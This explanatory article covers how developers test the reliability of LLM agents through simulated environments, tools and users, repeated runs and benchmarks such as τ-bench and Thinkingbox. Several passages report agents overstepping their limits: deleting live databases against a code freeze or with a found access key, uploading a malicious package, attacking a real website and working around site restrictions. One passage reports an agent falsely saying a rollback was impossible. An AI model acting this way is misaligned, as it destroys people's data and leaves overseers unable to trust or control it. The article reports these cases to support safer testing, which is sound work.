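# Testing the reliability of LLM agents through simulation and repeated runs

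## What agent reliability means and how a simulated test runs

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses software tools to work over many steps towards a goal set by a person. Companies use agents to write and run code, search internal documents and serve customers. The same agent can complete a job once and fail at the identical job the next time, partly because the model's word choices are somewhat random and partly because a small difference early in a job can lead to quite different actions later. Reliability testing measures how often such failures happen and how much damage they cause. Developers do much of this testing in simulation. They build an artificial version of the agent's working environment, let the agent attempt a job there, check the result, reset everything and repeat.

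A passenger asks an airline's customer service agent to move her Friday flight to Saturday. The *model* takes in text and produces text, but it cannot look up or change a booking on its own. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model that keeps the conversation history, gives the model a list of tools, and carries out the tool calls the model writes. A *tool* is a function, such as looking up a reservation, listing Saturday's flights, or charging a card. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*, so changing either can change the test results.

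A *task* is one test case, with a starting state (her booking, the free seats, the fare rules), a goal, and a way to check the result. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task. Papers also call it a trial, sample or rollout. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The *grader* is the code, person or model that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to show why the grader matters. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

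### Two agents with the same score

An agent is reliable if it does a task consistently, under ordinary variation in requests and conditions, and causes limited harm when it fails. Reliability differs from capability, which means that the agent can do the task at all. The usual score for agents, an average success rate, mixes the two.

Suppose the airline tries two agents on 100 booking tasks and both average 80%. Agent A completes the same 80 tasks in every run and always fails the other 20, perhaps the bookings that involve an infant or a partner airline. Agent B has a one in five chance of failing any task on any run. On one pass through the 100 tasks, A scores exactly 80 and B usually scores between 72 and 88, so one pass isn't enough to tell them apart. On a second pass, A gets the same result on every task, while B gets a different result on about 32 of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).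 After ten passes, A has completed its 80 tasks every time, but B has done so for only about 11 tasks, since 0.8<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.107. The metric pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, measures this difference.

A is much easier to manage. The airline can find the 20 tasks that A fails and send bookings with infants or partner flights to human staff. It can't do this for B, because any booking might go wrong. B's advantage is that it can do every task, so a retry will often work if something detects the failure and the failure can be reversed, unlike giving up the last seat on a full flight.

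Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) tested a deployed agent that searches product documentation, running each of 739 questions ten times. The agent found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and all ten times for 50.9%. An agent of type A would have scored 61.5% on all three measures. An agent of type B would have found the page at least once for practically every question, and all ten times for fewer than 1%. The tested agent is much closer to type A, because it failed every time on about three in ten questions and its results varied on only 18.5%. These figures measure whether the agent retrieved the right page, which is a proxy for answering correctly, since an agent can answer correctly from a different page.

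Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that capability and reliability should be measured separately because more capable agents are not automatically more reliable. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car safety, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an airline handling 10,000 changes a day would still get 100 of them wrong at 99% accuracy. They are answering the objection that people may not care how the remaining failures behave once accuracy is high enough. They think autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate problem. They offer this range as a judgement, without deriving it, and the right figure surely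 depends on how serious a failure would be.

### What failures have looked like in deployment

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then produced a message that a rollback was impossible. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development and production databases, so that an agent working on a draft could no longer reach the real data.

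An agent working in a test environment can still damage the live system. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. It was in a staging environment, which is a copy of a product where developers try out changes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relates the founder's account of what followed. The agent hit a problem with a credential, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete stored data that turned out to belong to the live database. The backups were lost too, all within nine seconds, and rental customers lost reservations before the hosting company restored the data.

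Both agents deleted a database when they should not have, which is technically easy and so not a failure of capability in the ordinary sense. The reports don't include how many other sessions under a code freeze passed without trouble, so we can't tell from them whether Replit's agent broke freezes regularly or once in ten thousand sessions. Lemkin did write that it broke the freeze again when he retried, which suggests it did so regularly. A developer can answer this sort of question with a test: restore the same database and the same freeze a few hundred times, run the agent each time, and count the deletions.

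### Why runs of the same task differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token.

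Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is processing. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

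In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at each model's recommended temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature zero did not make overall scores steadier from one pass to the next. For one agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, it lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation between passes stayed at 1.0 percentage point. It did make that agent's runs diverge later, moving the median first difference from the 5th token to the 56th, but that is still very early in a trajectory.

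In one pair of runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, a model at temperature zero had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then the model planned to "search for the Paginator class" in one and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and eventually inserted the method in a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The researchers interpret this as one early difference cascading through the run. A single pair cannot prove that, since numerical noise also affected later steps, but it does show that a successful run and a failed one can start almost identically.

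Tests of the documentation agent give broader evidence that early choices matter. Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs of the same question, and in about a quarter of the pairs the two answers differed in substance. They then looked for the first step where the two runs differed. In 43.9% of the differing pairs it was a search step, and in 20.1% it was the number of searches the agent launched in the first round. In 18% of the pairs, the steps matched all the way to the final answer. The exact shares depend on similarity thresholds that the researchers did not vary.

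The people an agent talks to are another source of variation. One passenger gives her booking code in the first message, another gives it only when asked, and a third changes her travel date halfway through. Each reply changes what the agent should do next, which is why the AI researcher Zhou Yu, interviewed for InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, argues that fixed reference answers cannot test a conversational agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes two more sources of variation, both outside the model being tested. External services can behave differently from one call to the next, and a language model used as a grader may give the same trajectory a pass on one occasion and a fail on another.

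Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). Real agents repair some mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but repairs use up steps, and most tests cap the number of steps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, describes agents that spent 50 steps on an unfamiliar screen element and then had too few left to recover. In the same test, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

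Testers can remove much of this variation on some tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran its agents at temperature zero against a simulated clock, with every random element in the environment fixed in advance. It reports that 86.6% of its 733 combinations of model and task gave the same result on three runs, and that most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, largely ones where timing mattered. This figure makes the agents look somewhat more reliable than they are, because three failures in a row count as agreement, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will still succeed three times in a row in 73% of cases. Removing variation also makes the test less realistic, because the behavior of an airline's real passengers is not fixed in advance.

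### One simulated run, from reset to verdict

For the flight change, a single run might go as follows.

1. **Reset.** Software restores the *test environment*, the artificial world in which the run takes place. Its database holds the passenger's Friday booking, a full Saturday morning flight, a Saturday afternoon flight with seats, and a rule that allows changes for a $60 fee. Nothing from earlier runs remains.
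2. **Request.** A *simulated user* sends the first message. This is usually a second language model with private instructions: she wants Saturday, she will pay up to $100, and she gives her booking code only when asked.
3. **Action.** The scaffold passes the message to the agent's model along with the history and the list of tools. The model writes either a reply or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, a simulated tool reads or changes the artificial database and returns a result, which the scaffold adds to the history. The cycle continues until the conversation ends or the agent reaches its step limit. A tester who wants harsher conditions can reword the request (a *perturbation*) or make the flight search time out (*fault injection*).
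4. **Grading.** The grader compares the final database with the required one: a seat on the afternoon flight, the Friday seat released, one charge of $60, and no other record altered. An *LLM judge*, a language model that works as a grader, may also read the trajectory for things the database cannot show, such as whether the agent mentioned the fee before charging the card.
5. **Repetition.** The software stores the verdict and the trajectory, resets the environment and starts the same task again.

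Two failed runs of this task can differ greatly in how much harm they would have done. In one, the agent never calls the change tool and tells the passenger that it hasn't changed her flight, which wastes her time. In another, it gives up her Friday seat before checking Saturday's flights, picks the full flight, and leaves her with no seat. Both count as zero in a plain success rate, so a reliability test also has to measure how bad the failures are.

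### Why live customers cannot replace the simulation

An airline could instead watch the agent serve real passengers, who make requests that no test designer thought of. But it could not repeat a run from the same starting point once the agent had changed a booking. Live traffic also has no answer key, so many failures surface only when someone complains. Anthropic's guide notes that monitoring catches problems after they have reached users, and that comparing two versions of an agent on live traffic takes days or weeks. Anthropic also warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real usage.

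The test environment has to actually be separate from live systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

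## Building the test environment and its simulated tools

A test environment has to give the agent a world it can change and then restore that world exactly. Thinkingbox is a recent example of such a *sandbox*, a closed-off place to run software. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), a team based largely at Microsoft, released it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* with 507 tasks from five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and personnel desk.

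### The parts of a task

Li and colleagues define a task as x = (b<sub>0</sub>, g, T, U, C).

- b<sub>0</sub> is the initial *backend* state, meaning the contents of the databases behind the company's systems. The shop has 11 such systems, with 86 rows of data in 22 tables.
- g is the user's goal. It consists of an opening request and some further facts that the user gives only if the agent asks.
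- T is the set of tools. The shop has 17 that read data and 16 that change it.
- U is the set of rules that the simulated user follows.
- C is a list of checks, which neither the agent nor the simulated user can see.

The agent also receives the company's written policy, which runs from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel service. It needs this because the tools don't enforce all the rules. In one insurance task, a customer who has already had two payment extensions in a year, the limit for her tier, asks for a third. The extension tool grants it without an error. If the tools blocked every forbidden action, the test could not show whether the agent follows the policy.

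Researchers call this kind of setup a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Decision process" means the agent chooses one action after another, and each action can change the state of the environment. "Markov" means the probability of each outcome depends only on the full current state and the agent's next action. "Partially observable" means the agent never sees the full state. In Thinkingbox, the full state contains the database, what the simulated user privately knows, a log of events, and whether the run is still going. The agent sees only the messages and tool results so far, and must choose its next action based on those.

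An agent starts a task without some of the facts it needs, so a good agent asks questions and looks things up before it acts. A customer service agent, for example, doesn't know whether an order has shipped until it calls the order tool. A tester can make a task harder without changing the database by moving a fact out of the opening request, so that the user gives it only when asked.

The formal description also shows where runs can vary. Thinkingbox starts every run of a task from the same state, and its tools are ordinary code. If two runs end differently, the cause should be the agent or the simulated user's wording, which a language model generates.

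### A refund request, from reset to side effects

One of the runs Li and colleagues publish in full is about a late parcel. Before the run starts, Thinkingbox restores the shop's databases and opens an isolated session with the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The simulated clock is set to 1 October 2025.

The simulated customer complains that her order is more than two weeks late and demands a full refund or a large discount. The agent asks for an order number or email address, and she gives both. The agent then makes three calls at once, to the order, shipping and customer systems. It learns that her $745 stand mixer was due on 16 September and is stuck at a distribution center in Nashville, and that the shop has classified her as a "bonus hunter". It also searches the shop's policies, which count a parcel as delayed if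 it is stuck for more than seven days past its due date. If a delayed order is over $500, regular customers may get 10% back, but bonus hunters get only information.

The agent correctly refuses the refund and opens a support ticket. Then it marks the ticket as solved and ends the conversation with a stray half-sentence.

Thinkingbox now extracts the *side effects*, the lasting changes the run made to the backend. It compares the final database with the one expected for this task, first using a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) and then field by field. The run fails because the ticket was marked as solved when it should have been on hold, since the carrier had not yet sorted out the delivery. In a real shop, this mistake would probably mean that nobody followed up on the mixer.

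An exact comparison like this only works if the environment also controls details unrelated to the agent's skill, such as timestamps. The ticket in this run was created at 13:00:05 and last changed at 13:00:10. A published run of a different task, a membership upgrade, has the same two times, so the ticket system evidently runs on a simulated clock. With a real clock, every run would produce different timestamps and fail the comparison.

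### Why runs must not share anything

Thinkingbox gives each run its own session and its own copy of the data. Li and colleagues warn that if two attempts share database rows, cached tool state or side effects, repeated-run scores become unreliable. The errors can be large, and they can make scores too high or too low.

If an agent succeeds at the airline's flight change 70% of the time and the database is properly reset between runs, the probability that all ten runs succeed is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Now suppose nobody resets the database, failed runs don't change it, and the agent doesn't alter a booking that is already correct. Once one run has moved the passenger to Saturday, every later run starts from the desired result and passes. The probability that all ten runs pass is then 70%, because it depends only on the first run. The average success rate over the ten runs rises from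 70% to about 96%.

Without a reset, the mixer task would go wrong in the opposite way. A perfect agent opens one ticket and puts it on hold, so the database should contain only one new ticket at the end of a run. The second run would add another ticket and fail, as would every later run. The agent would pass only one run in ten and appear very unreliable.

Shared caches cause subtler errors. A flight search tool that caches its last result may show a seat that an earlier run has taken, which makes the agent look careless when the environment is at fault. When runs happen in parallel, the result can also depend on which run reaches the database first, so a tester may be unable to reproduce a failure. Thinkingbox runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model, many of them in parallel.

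### Four ways to simulate a tool

A simulated tool should behave like the real one, cost little, and return the same result whenever the agent makes the same call in the same situation. None of the usual methods does well on all three.

| Method | Fidelity | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded replica over a database | Good for the behavior that someone has coded | Much work to build, very cheap to run | Exact |
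| Recorded replies | Exact for calls in the recording | Needs access to the real tool once, then cheap | Exact for recorded calls |
| Language model playing the tool | Plausible, but weak at remembering changes | Quick to build, at least one model call per tool call | Varies from run to run |
| Real service in a sandbox | Highest | Accounts, fees and a way to restore data | Depends on how much the tester can reset |

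Thinkingbox uses coded replicas. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential test of customer service agents, likewise implements each tool as a Python function that reads or changes a small database. The same call on the same data always gives the same result. However, a replica may be tidier than the original, particularly when something goes wrong.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared replicas of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the real tools, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each interaction, the researchers inferred what data the real system had held beforehand and loaded it into the replica, which might otherwise have failed only because it lacked a particular user. A version based on the documentation alone returned generic error messages, while replicas based on observed behavior reproduced the real server's error codes and reply structure.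 Agents often use the error message to decide how to recover from a failure, so a reliability test needs these details.

A tester with access to the real tool can also record its replies and play them back, as *Firefly* (2026) does. When an agent makes a call, software looks for similar recorded calls, and a language model decides what to do with them. If a recorded call means the same thing, for example because only a search term has changed from singular to plural, the agent gets the recorded reply unchanged. If the difference is minor, the model writes a new reply based on the recorded ones. If nothing matches, the agent gets an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones.

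Replaying recorded tool responses keeps the answer key valid when live data, such as the weather, changes from day to day. But a sensible call that wasn't recorded may produce an error that the real tool would never have given, which penalizes agents that take an unusual approach. Recordings also work better for tools that look up data than for tools that change it. If an agent cancels a flight, a response recorded before the cancellation still shows the booking.

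The easiest way to add a new tool to a test environment is to have a language model simulate it. A tester can then try an agent on a tool that nobody has built, such as one for bank transfers. ToolEmu (2023) was an early system of this kind. According to Yao and colleagues, it focused on exposing the safety risks of agents that misuse tools. In *SynthTools* (2025), the model receives the tool's specification and a description of the current state of the task. It checks whether the agent's call is complete and consistent with that state, then writes either an error message or a plausible result. A language model judge also filters out tools whose specifications tend to cause errors.

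The main weakness of this method is that simulated replies can fail to reflect changes the agent made earlier. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) had a language model judge 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 successful trajectories, and the model rated 96.0% of them valid. Among replies that had to reflect an earlier change, only 88.7% were both valid and consistent with the history. The trajectories averaged about 27 calls, so if errors were independent, only about a third of trajectories that long would be free of them (0.96<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.33). Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher. But the sample left out failed trajectories, and bad simulated replies may have caused some of those failures.

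*EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace an environment written in ordinary code, cites earlier findings that models predict a program's results less accurately as the number of linked updates grows. Business tasks consist largely of linked updates. To limit the problem, *Gecko* (2026) keeps a compact summary of what earlier calls have changed and gives it to the model with each new call.

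*Gecko* also measured how much the remaining errors affect judgments of task success. A language model judged the tasks once with results from real tools and once with results from simulated ones. It correctly identified 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases. If those rates held elsewhere, an agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time would score about 92% with real tools and 87% with simulated ones.

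Fidelity is also awkward to measure, because some parts of a good simulated reply, such as an arbitrary booking number, can't match the real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) therefore first sorts the contents of a reply by type, since generated IDs and timestamps need different checks from facts. It then compares the simulated reply with the real one on five dimensions, including format, factual agreement and coherence with earlier calls.

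Language models seem reasonable for simulating tools when the goal is to explore unusual situations or produce training data. Their drawback for repeated runs is that an agent may succeed once and fail the next time because the simulated tool behaved differently.

Finally, a tester can connect the agent to working software. Li and colleagues point to MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas, which use real MCP servers, and to MCPMark, which gives each task a defined initial state and a program that checks the result. The tester gets real error messages and quirks without having to simulate them, but has to restore the data after each run, and the provider may change the service between tests. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, MCP-Atlas has neither a backend that keeps changes nor a check for unwanted side effects. An agent that handles refunds needs a test with both, even if that test is less realistic.

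### Making tasks and discarding bad ones

Thinkingbox's tasks are based on real support cases that companies had shared privately. Li and colleagues kept the structure of these cases, such as which request needs whose approval, and invented all the people and records. They first wrote workflow templates, such as one for a customer who wants to change or refund part of an order. They then turned each template into tasks by adding a database, a simulated user, a policy and checks. Finally, they ran every task and removed those with broken tools, contradictory data, ambiguous goals or conversations that repeatedly failed to end. Reviewers also made sure that an agent would fail if it did nothing.

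This filtering limits the benchmark to tasks with exactly one acceptable final state, so it leaves out cases where two experienced employees might reasonably do different things.

Tasks can also come from combining small faults. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, used this method for a phone company's technical support. Each fault has three parts:

- an *initialization* function that breaks something, for example by switching the phone to airplane mode;
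- a *solution* function that repairs it, here by switching airplane mode off;
- an *assertion* function that tests the result, for example whether the phone has service.

Faults that exclude one another, or are alternatives, go into the same group. The generator picks at most one fault from each group and combines their functions into a task. Three groups containing one, two and two faults would give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, including the one with no fault. The real generator has 15 groups and three kinds of complaint (no service, no mobile data, and picture messages that won't send). It produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 114.

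The main advantage is that a program can prove each task solvable. It applies the faults and then the repairs, confirming that the problem persists until the last repair and that all the assertions then hold. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an independent guide to the published code, adds that the program does this in a fresh environment and checks that the phone works before applying any fault. Some faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN, have no repair. The correct action is then to transfer the customer to a human, as in 32 of the generated tasks. These tasks catch agents that falsely claim to have fixed the problem.

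In the copy of the code examined for the guide, the file intended for the smaller sample held all 2,285 tasks, so two teams could report telecom scores from quite different sets. The large set is less varied than its size suggests, because an agent that can't handle one fault may fail every task that contains it.

Hand-written tasks have no such proof, so their writers look for defects by running agents on them. A common defect is an incomplete instruction. If a simulated customer has no preferred payment method, she may choose a different card in each run, and the final database will differ even when the agent does everything right. To find these gaps, Yao and colleagues ran an agent more than 40 times on each retail task and examined every task with a success rate at or near zero. This method doesn't catch tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues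 (2026) had two reviewers who had not written the tasks work through each one by hand. After the experiments, they also checked all the trajectories for unintended shortcuts.

### How the τ-bench family grew

The τ-bench series, from the customer service software company Sierra, shows how test designers have gradually made their environments more like real workplaces. The original *τ-bench*, released in June 2024, had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a simulated user, and a policy that the agent received in full at the start. In one example, a passenger wants to change the destination of a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The paper also introduced the pass^k metric, because a company that serves millions of customers needs an agent to succeed at the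 same task every time.

In that design only the agent could act, but in technical support the agent can't reach the customer's phone. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 with a telecom domain in which the user has tools too. The simulated phone has its own database and 30 functions, half of which change the phone's state. To restore roaming, for instance, the agent may have to enable it on the account while the user enables it on the phone. Barres and colleagues also ran a version where the agent controlled everything. Success on a single run was about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a user instead, so an agent can evidently know the repair and still fail to talk someone through it.

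The next release, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), no longer gives the agent a complete set of instructions. In its banking domain, the agent has to search 698 documents on 21 product categories. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use any of another 51 only after finding that tool's name in the documents. On average, a task requires nine to ten tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and her transaction history mean that the agent has to cancel it instead.

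Writing 698 documents that don't contradict one another is hard. Shi and colleagues therefore started with a structured database of products and their properties, such as fees and interest rates, and had language models turn it into articles. They could then check a task against the database. For example, if a customer wants a savings account with interest below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fees, exactly one account should qualify.

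The best model at release succeeded in 25.5% of runs. When the researchers gave models the necessary documents directly, the best score was only 39.7%, so search was only part of the difficulty. By May 2026, the best score without being given the documents had reached 37.4%, according to Barres. The same release corrected older tasks and added a voice test with accents, street noise, poor connections and callers who interrupt. Sierra reports that voice agents succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions, compared with about 54% for text models without extended reasoning.

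*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest member of the family, tests whether an AI system can build a customer service agent. It gives a coding agent the kind of material a new contractor might receive, with a company's policy split into single facts and scattered across 2,868 items such as handbooks, chat logs, spreadsheets and recordings. The coding agent can learn some facts only by asking a simulated client. The finished agent then serves simulated customers whom the builder has never seen, and it loses 10 percentage points from its score if its average cost per conversation is 10% over budget.

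Several design choices correct weaknesses in the older environments. Language models may have seen the public airline and retail rules in training, so Shi and colleagues renamed the companies and changed every policy value. They also made some tools harder to use by giving the finished agent an interface that may depart from its documentation in nine ways. For example, the interface may make a change and then report a timeout, so an agent that simply tries again may charge a customer twice. The defects are deterministic, so a tester can repeat the run exactly.

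On the 53 tasks in Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulations, while reference agents built by human experts passed 82.2%. Part of the gap came from poor testing. The paper notes that a developer can only find out whether an agent's design works by running it. The coding agents wrote tests from their own understanding of the company's rules, so if they missed a rule, they didn't test for it.

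### Keeping the environment away from live systems

A reset restores only what the environment controls, so it can't undo a form submitted to a real website. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites during both tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

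The July incident with the testing partner shows why a test environment needs technical barriers as well as instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". This was false because of a configuration error. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. If a test environment has a leak like this, running each task 20 times gives the agent 20 chances to do real damage.

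Testers can block network traffic using controls the agent can't change, so the block works whatever the agent believes. They can also keep real passwords and access keys out of the environment, which would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. τ^τ-bench gives the coding agent no internet access and runs the client's database on a separate trusted machine. These restrictions protect the outside world, and they also protect the score because the agent can't look up a solution online or read the database directly.

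Testing without live access mainly makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic. The tester has to use copies or recordings of websites, which may lack the pop-ups, expired sessions and odd forms that cause real agents to fail.

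## Simulating the users an agent talks to

In the flight-change test, the agent can get the booking code only from the passenger, so whoever plays the passenger partly controls how hard the task is. Testers usually have a language model play the user from written instructions, because tests can require too many conversations for people to do it. Thinkingbox alone requires 10,140 for each model tested. The simulated user words its replies differently in each run and sometimes breaks its instructions, which adds variation that the agent doesn't cause.

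### The instructions and the conversation they produce

An airline might write these instructions for the passenger. The agent never sees them.

- *Goal:* fly on Saturday instead of Friday, land before 6 pm, and pay at most $100 for the change.
- *Opening request:* "Hi, I need to fly Saturday, not Friday."
- *Facts to give only when asked:* her name is Ana Ruiz and her booking code is QX41T7.
- *Facts she doesn't know:* what type of fare she bought.
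- *Persona:* in a hurry, typing on a phone.
- *Rules of conduct:* invent nothing, keep the same goal, answer only what the agent asks.
- *Stopping signal:* send a code word once the agent has confirmed the change or refused it.

The software sends the opening request word for word. The agent asks for a name and booking code, and the model replies "Ana Ruiz, QX41T7". When the agent asks about her fare type, the model answers that it doesn't know, so the agent has to look the fare up. The agent then offers a flight that lands at 7:15 pm. The model replies "Too late, I have to land before 6." The agent finds one that lands at 4:50 pm for a $60 fee, the model accepts, and the agent changes the booking. The model sends the code word and the run ends.

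If the model simulating the user had included all the user's information in its first message, the agent would not have needed to ask for anything. If the simulated user had accepted the 7:15 flight, the agent would have booked it, and the final database would have been wrong.

Li and colleagues publish the full instructions for Thinkingbox's simulated user. The user model (GPT-5.4-mini) receives the facts for the task and the visible conversation, but no tool calls or database contents. It must copy names, dates and numbers exactly, and reply "I don't know" if it can't answer any part of a question. It must also refuse to do the agent's work, such as drafting a text. In Thinkingbox the agent ends the conversation, or the software stops it after ten user replies. In τ-bench the simulated user sends the stopping signal, so it can end a run before the agent has finished.

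### Prompted users, users with tools and trained users

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose model that receives such instructions as a prompt. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how well seven models follow such instructions. Each model played the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model wrote roughly six criteria based on the user's private instructions, and a conversation counted as faithful only if the simulated user met all of them. The share of faithful conversations ranged from 60% to 86% across the seven models.

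The simulated users' most common failure was giving facts too early. One simulated phone customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although its instructions told it to wait for the agent to ask. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and in some cases raised it. But in successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user gave facts early, so a tester who looks only at the success rate won't notice that the task has become easier.

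In *dual control* tasks, such as τ²-bench's phone-support tasks, both the agent and the simulated user have tools. This should make the user's statements about the phone more accurate, because they can be based on tool results. But Jain and Sandhu found that the model playing the user may ignore the tools or their results. In one run, Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another, it said a picture message had gone through even though the last check had failed.

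The tool log makes some of these errors easy to detect. It showed that the user had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 phone-support runs. The LLM judge had found nothing wrong with 23 of those runs, so a tester who has the log shouldn't rely on a judge alone.

Other researchers train models specifically to imitate users, because developers train chat models to be helpful and thorough, while customers are often vague and brief. One such model, UserLM-8B, writes less like an assistant. It still has to follow the instructions for the task, though, and models trained this way have had trouble doing so in tests.

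Difficult customers are harder to simulate. They may misremember an order number, change their minds or get angry after the second failed attempt. A tester can write a change of mind into the instructions, as some of τ-bench's retail tasks do, but the model playing the customer then changes its mind as told and stays polite. Thinkingbox's instructions forbid the simulated user to invent facts or change its goal. Li and colleagues chose this to make comparisons between agents fair, and they acknowledge that their scores apply only to cooperative users. That may be enough for an airline choosing between two agents, but to estimate how many real passengers will end up with the wrong flight, it needs simulated users who behave more like them.

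### Callers with accents, noise and interruptions

On the phone, the agent also has to hear the customer correctly and stop talking at the right time. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into simulated phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, including fillers such as "um", and a speech synthesizer reads them in one of seven voices. Software then adds background sounds such as traffic or a barking dog, compresses the audio as a phone line would, and drops small pieces of it.

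The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so both can talk at once. The caller normally waits for a second of silence before replying. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether it should murmur "mm-hmm". The simulation has its own clock, so the caller's model can take as long as it needs without causing a pause in the call. The caller reads a transcript of the agent's words, a simplification that means it can't mishear them.

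GPT-5 succeeded on 85% of the tasks in text, while the voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, managed 51% at best with clean audio and 38% with all the effects turned on. The effects cost Google's agent 5 points and the other two 12 to 14. Ray and colleagues also added the effects separately on the 114 retail tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
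| Noise and line faults | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions, murmurs, coughs | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, but the drop was 18 points for xAI's agent and only one for Google's. The accents were produced by synthetic voices, so real ones may have a different effect. There were so few tasks that gaps of four or five points could be due to chance, probably including xAI's gain when callers interrupted. Agents commonly failed at the identity check because they got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out, and no later step could then succeed.

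Voice agents have improved quickly. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* shows that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%.

Scores from different testers can differ. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 52.1%, 15 points below Sierra's figure. Different caller settings might explain some of the gap. Artificial Analysis notes that it tests OpenAI's GPT-Live models with a different caller setting from all the other models, and with extra instructions for the agent.

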